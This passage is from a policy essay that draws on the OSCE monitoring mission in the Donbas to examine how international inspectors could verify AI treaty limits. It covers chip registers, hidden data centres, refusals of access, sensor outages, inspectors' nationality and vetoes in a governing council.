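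Closing the mission earlier would certainly have deprived repair crews of the people who arranged their truces, while it might have led governments to confront Russia more firmly. A strict reading of the brief might suggest an earlier closure, but Friedrich and Mackiewicz do not say that the OSCE should have left. They recommend that governments regularly check whether a mission's benefits still outweigh its harms.

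## What the mission's experience implies for international inspectors of AI

An international agreement on AI would probably limit how powerful a system anyone may build. Companies train the most capable systems by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. This takes thousands of specialised chips, often running for months in data centres. Inspectors could visit the data centres that a state has declared, count the chips and check that no training run exceeds the agreed size. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain the development of such systems in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

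As of early December 2026, no treaty provides for international inspectors of AI. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Their presidents met again in Shenzhen in November and, according to the US treasury secretary, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A week later neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, conclude in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification arrangements acceptable to both countries still need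 research, testing and talks with officials and industry.

### Three proposals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, has published a draft treaty with detailed rules for inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs that take more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for those that take more than 10^22. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility.

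The draft would place inspectors representing the United States and China wherever a run needed approval, and both would have to agree in writing before it started. A state that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice. The host would have 24 hours to open the site, and both the host and the requesting state would have to approve the team.

The draft is less complete on refused access. Inspectors may block a training run if they cannot see enough of its data, and operators must switch off chips whose use nobody can verify. But the draft sets no specific penalty for refusing a challenge inspection. The governing council could find a violation and call for sanctions if its members agreed.

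*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by RAND researchers, describes six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three, which depend on people, are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The paper deliberately leaves open which organisation would do the checking, and so does not settle the inspectors' nationality. It is clearer than the draft treaty about what could follow if a party refuses to cooperate. States could presume that the party is hiding a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or define the refusal itself as a violation.

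In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) would have human inspectors confirm at the outset that a data centre's hardware complies, recheck parts of it after maintenance or a challenge, and make random visits. Their discussion of inspectors covers what inspectors would do and could see, but not where they would come from or what would happen if a host turned them away. Harack and colleagues think states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort.

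The AI verification research cited here takes many of its precedents from nuclear and chemical arms control. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, also examines the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Ukraine mission adds a case in which the parties accepted monitors on paper and then obstructed them for years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes substantial political will to cooperate, which the mission lacked. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls for exercises that test how a state might evade verification, and these could try the many tactics used against monitors in the Donbas. The parallels with Ukraine that follow are inferences from the mission's record, not findings of the AI researchers.

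### What would be easier than in the Donbas

Inspectors in a data centre would not normally work under fire, so their governments would have less reason to keep them at home. This could change in a crisis, because the draft treaty permits military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort, and its inspectors would be working beside that hardware.

Large data centres stay in place, so AI inspectors could return to the same halls and check for the same chips by serial number, whereas the mission had to watch guns that moved at night. The inspectors' central rule would also be clearer, because it would limit the number of computing operations, while the Minsk agreements never defined a ceasefire violation. Governments would still argue about where to set the limit, because better methods let developers achieve the same result with fewer operations each year.

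AI inspectors could also have much better records than the mission had. An operator can run a training log through a mathematical function that turns it into a short string of characters, and give the string to the inspectors while keeping the log secret. If anyone later alters the log, it will no longer produce the same string. Inspectors can then ask to see a few randomly chosen parts instead of the whole log. A monitor who heard a burst of gunfire near Avdiivka had nothing comparable to check afterwards. But the technique only shows that nobody has changed the log since the operator handed over the string, so an operator who wrote a false log in the first place would still pass the test.

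### Declared chips and hidden data centres

The mission could not verify the withdrawal of heavy weapons because neither side declared what it had. The draft treaty would require each state to submit a register of its larger chip clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register would give locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. Broken chips would count as working until the inspectorate certified their destruction, so an operator could not report working chips as broken and run them somewhere else.

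Inspectors could also compare the register with records that the host does not control, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI processors. Suppose manufacturers' records show that a state received 500,000 chips, but its register lists only 470,000. The inspectors would then know to ask about the other 30,000. The mission had no comparable supplier records for howitzers. The comparison works less well for smuggled chips or those a state makes itself, as China increasingly does, and even a perfect count would not show what the chips are computing.

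Governments might withhold their chip registers for fear of giving others a list of targets, which is probably why the armies in the Donbas withheld theirs. The register would be such a list under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, who want states to concentrate their chips partly so that others can disable them if the agreement breaks down. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to resist revealing where all their chips are, and propose hardware that would let others monitor a chip without locating it accurately. A simpler precaution may be to exchange the registers before the agreement takes effect, because the parties at Minsk signed first and never supplied the missing declarations.

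A register of data centres can look complete and still omit an entire site, much as the mission could miss what crossed the open border with Russia. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect that those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

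The smaller sites matter because a state could exceed the draft's limit at one that its rivals might never find. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10^24 operations. At the same efficiency, 100 would need about four months and 1,000 about 12 days. A looser limit would be easier to police, and Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of chips for several months.

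A hidden data centre is easier to detect than a lorry on a dirt track. It draws electricity, needs technicians and stays in one place, so satellites and informers have months to find it. Random visits to declared sites would not find it, and an inspectorate that published only the results of those visits would make compliance look better than it was.

### Secrets as grounds for refusal

Guards in the Donbas could cite mines as a reason to stop a patrol, and the patrol could not safely check whether the claim was true. Hosts of an AI inspection could cite trade secrets or national security in the same way to restrict access to a data centre. A leading model's weights, training methods and customer data are real secrets, and inspectors often cannot tell whether a host's objection is honest without seeing what it wants to hide.

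Under the draft treaty, foreign inspectors might get less physical access to the more sensitive facilities, where verification would rely more on automated checks. Scher and colleagues expect this to make the agreement more acceptable, but concede that other states might find it unfair. A government that planned to cheat would also learn which kind of facility to use.

Secrecy is easier to work around than a minefield, though. Harack and colleagues argue that inspectors relying on their own senses in a data centre would learn little beyond the layout, hardware and connections between machines that they came to check. Nuclear weapons inspectors have worked with covered equipment and taken measurements from outside instead of looking at the object itself. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without making states or firms expose their secrets.

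If a host has a real secret to protect, an agreement could therefore require it to cover the machine, restrict the inspectors' route and let them in. States could also avoid many of these disputes by keeping military equipment out of AI data centres, as Harack and colleagues advise.

### The value of a refusal: an illustration

Suppose a state has 40 declared data centres, two of which are in breach. Inspectors visit ten at random, and a visit to a site in breach always exposes it. The inspectors miss both only if both are among the 30 sites they don't visit. The chance of this is 30/40 × 29/39, or about 56%, so they have about a 44% chance of finding at least one.

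Now suppose the host may refuse access to any four sites without penalty. It closes the two sites in breach and two compliant ones as cover. The inspectors choose their ten from the remaining 36 and find no breach, and they would find none even if they visited all 36.

A mandatory follow-up changes the result. In the table, inspectors make their ten ordinary visits and then choose at random among the four sites the host refused.

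| Rule | Chance of exposing at least one breach |
|---|---|
| Ten random visits, no refusals allowed | 44% |
| Four refusals allowed, no follow-up | 0% |
| Four refusals, one follow-up visit | 50% |
| Four refusals, two follow-up visits | 83% |
| Four refusals, all four sites visited | 100% |

One follow-up visit is worth more than ten random visits because the host has narrowed the search from 40 sites to four. A host that expected even one follow-up would do better to open every site and accept the 44% risk of detection.

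These figures assume that the evidence is still there when the inspectors return. If the evidence at each site in breach has a 50% chance of surviving the delay, inspectors who visit all four refused sites will expose a breach 75% of the time. The draft treaty's 24-hour limit would help, as would its provision for searching vehicles that leave the site in the meantime. But an operator can erase a model, or send it out over a network, without any vehicle leaving the site.

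If each refusal counted as a breach, the host would have no reason to close the two sites in advance, since doing so would guarantee a breach. It could instead wait to see which sites the inspectors chose, and refuse only if they picked one where it had committed a violation. A host that loses less by refusing than by being caught will refuse, so the penalty for refusal has to be at least as heavy as the penalty for the worst violation that refusal could hide. Presuming a substantive violation, as Baker and colleagues suggest, meets this condition, but treating refusal as a minor procedural fault would not.

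The presumption could be unfair to a host that had an honest reason to refuse access, such as a fire. The agreement could let the host rebut it by admitting inspectors to the same site within a few days, with the evidence preserved. The mission had neither remedy, so the guards at Zaichenko could refuse as often as they liked.

If inspectors making random visits recognise a breach only half the time, the original 44% chance of finding one also falls, to about 24%. Repeating the visits helps. Four rounds of ten, with a new random selection each round, have a 90% chance of reaching a site in breach at least once, provided the same two sites stay in breach throughout and the host cannot refuse.

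### Sensors in a building the host controls

The mission recorded hundreds of cases of jamming but could not tell which army was responsible. Responsibility should be easier to establish in a data centre, because the operator controls the doors, the power supply and most of the people who can reach the equipment. An agreement could therefore reasonably hold the host responsible for a camera that stops working.

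Under the draft treaty, operators would have to switch off chips whenever the inspectorate could not be sufficiently sure how they were being used. The host would therefore lose computing time during a monitoring outage, whereas in Ukraine interference with monitoring harmed only the mission.

Even short gaps in monitoring would matter. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s perform about 10^23 operations in three hours, which is the draft's limit for further training of an existing model. If inspectors allowed half a day for repairs, there would be enough time for a banned run, so the chips would have to stop almost as soon as monitoring failed.

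Such a strict rule could tempt a rival's intelligence service to disable a few sensors, shutting down a data centre and leaving the host to take the blame. Using two sets of sensors, made by different countries, would make this harder and would also let inspectors see when one set had simply broken.

Baker and colleagues intend their six layers to be largely independent, so that a state would have to defeat all of them. The mission's layers depended on one another, and a single rule confining vehicles to hard surfaces hampered its patrols, cameras and mid-range drones. The technical layers in a data centre could share a similar weakness, because someone has to enter the building to install and check the equipment. A host that kept inspectors out for a month could weaken several layers at once.

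### Inspectors who report home

Many people suspected the mission's Russian monitors of working for Moscow. Under the draft treaty, the technical body would officially send the United States and China everything it received or produced, including unfiltered inspection results. The two governments would then have less need for spies inside the inspectorate, and neither could complain that the other knew more.

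The arrangement would be worse for states other than the United States and China. A company in Japan or France would open its records to a technical body that had to share them with Washington and Beijing. The draft requires inspectors on challenge visits to report only information relevant to the agreement, but it does not similarly limit what the technical body shares with the two leading powers. Other states might refuse to join or declare as little as possible.

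The secrets an AI inspector could learn are also worth far more than those a monitor could pick up in the Donbas. The position of a trench loses its value when the soldiers move, but a good idea about training can be useful for years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for a given result by a factor of about seven. The draft forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices out of a facility, but they could still remember an idea like the transformer.

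How much an inspector could leak depends on the job. An inspector who counts machines would learn little that a competitor could use. But the draft also requires developers to submit all their training code and data for any run above 10^22 operations, so the staff who review this material would see the company's methods. A secrecy pledge like the one the mission's monitors signed would be much too weak for these reviewers.

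### Local staff and witnesses

Three of the mission's Ukrainian employees were still in Russian custody in December 2026. An AI inspectorate would also need interpreters and technicians who live in the host country, and it would rely on the host's own engineers to report violations. The host could still punish any of them after the inspectors had gone home.

Scher and colleagues' draft addresses the danger to witnesses by forbidding retaliation against whistleblowers and their relatives, and by obliging states to offer them asylum and travel documents. But the state that must refrain from punishing a witness may be the one the witness has accused. Russia's approval of the OSCE mission did not protect the mission's Ukrainian staff.

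The draft also allows a researcher's home state to oversee interviews, to ensure that the interviewers behave properly. An engineer who knew about a secret project would be unlikely to mention it in front of an official from the same government. Harack and colleagues add that a state with much at stake could keep such people away from the interviewers, or employ only those it trusted. Interviews that revealed nothing would therefore be weak evidence of compliance.

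The inspectorate could use witness accounts mainly to decide where to look, so that a public accusation rested on evidence from the site and did not reveal who had talked. It could also decide in advance to evacuate local employees and their families on the same terms as foreign staff, and obtain a written promise that local employees' immunity would outlast the agreement. A hostile government might break that promise, so evacuation is the better protection, but only if it happens before the borders close.

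Most AI inspections would take place in states that had joined the agreement and wanted to keep its benefits, so the danger would usually be lower than in occupied Donetsk. It would be greatest when a state was about to leave the agreement.

### Where governments would keep a veto

Russia could close the mission by refusing a single annual extension. The draft treaty avoids this by having no end date. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its larger chip clusters under supervision.

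The draft would still require consensus in its governing council, however. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree to most decisions, including approving a challenge inspection. The text does not exclude the suspected state from the vote, so either power could block an inspection of its own territory. In the illustration above, this would amount to an unlimited number of free refusals at undeclared sites.

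The council would also adopt the budget and appoint the head of the inspectorate. Either government could therefore leave the inspectors without money or leadership while staying in the treaty. This might be more attractive than withdrawing, because the state could keep its chips.

The outcome of a deadlock depends on the default in the rules. A large training run needs the approval of both countries' inspectors, so it does not start if they disagree. A challenge inspection also needs both countries' approval, so a disagreement blocks the inspection and protects the suspect. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model for these visits, has the opposite default. Its challenge inspections go ahead unless three quarters of the convention's council vote against them, and the two states concerned may not vote.

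The draft's council has only two members, so it could not hold such a vote, but it could let each member order a limited number of inspections without the other's consent. The draft already caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country, which would limit harassment. Likewise, the previous year's budget could continue until the council agreed on a new one. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) lists how an international AI institution would make its main decisions as a subject for further research. The mission's experience suggests settling at least these defaults before anyone signs.

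Washington and Beijing might reject any agreement that let a rival send inspectors without their consent. The OSCE mission existed only because of a similar concession, and a weak inspectorate might still be better than none. But if the governments accept one, they should not describe a lack of findings at undeclared sites as verification.

### Who should inspect

Inspection teams drawn from many countries would most closely resemble the Ukraine mission. They would again make findings more credible, but they would also spread secrets widely, since a team from eight countries could report what it learned to eight governments. Such teams would be much better suited to counting chips, where there is little to steal, than to reviewing code.

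Friedrich and Mackiewicz would keep nationals of the warring parties out of a future ceasefire mission. That rule would work poorly for AI inspectors, because every state they visited would normally be a party to the agreement. An inspectorate could exclude only Americans and Chinese, but it would lose many of the people most likely to recognise an unfamiliar training method. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and all the companies they name in that estimate are American or Chinese. The mission applied a narrower rule to Ukrainians, who could not monitor their own country. Applying that rule to every AI inspector would lose much less expertise.

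The draft treaty pairs an American inspector with a Chinese one, so each has a reason to catch what the other would rather overlook. Each should be able to report alone, with the same evidence attached, because either could suppress a finding if both had to sign a joint report. Their power to stop a training run also needs a limit. Under the current draft, an inspector could hold up a competitor's run for commercial reasons, and the other side could retaliate. Requiring written reasons, followed by a quick technical review, would make such motives harder to conceal. A third inspector from another country would give smaller states some assurance that the two powers were not trading favours.

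A host could also use its right to approve a challenge team to obstruct inspections. Ukraine could not reject individual monitors, but a state that can reject any number of inspectors can keep doing so until no competent ones remain. The draft provides for lists of approved inspectors, which states could settle in advance. A host would then have to admit any listed inspector it had not objected to by a fixed date.

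Restricting who can see which data would protect secrets more directly than any rule about inspectors' nationality. Access should depend on each inspector's task, because China would have no reason to believe what a file showed if only Western staff could open it. A small team of Chinese and Western inspectors could read training code in a sealed room at the data centre, which the inspectors who counted chips would never enter. The team would report whether the training run complied without revealing the training method.

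Software could eventually replace most of that team by running the test and returning only a yes or a no. Both governments would first have to be satisfied that the software and the machine it ran on worked as claimed. Harack and colleagues propose using a data centre that each side has verified, together with specially built monitoring hardware. Neither is ready, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Under an agreement signed before then, inspectors would have to enter the data centres, and both governments would have to accept that some inspectors would tell their own governments what they had learned.
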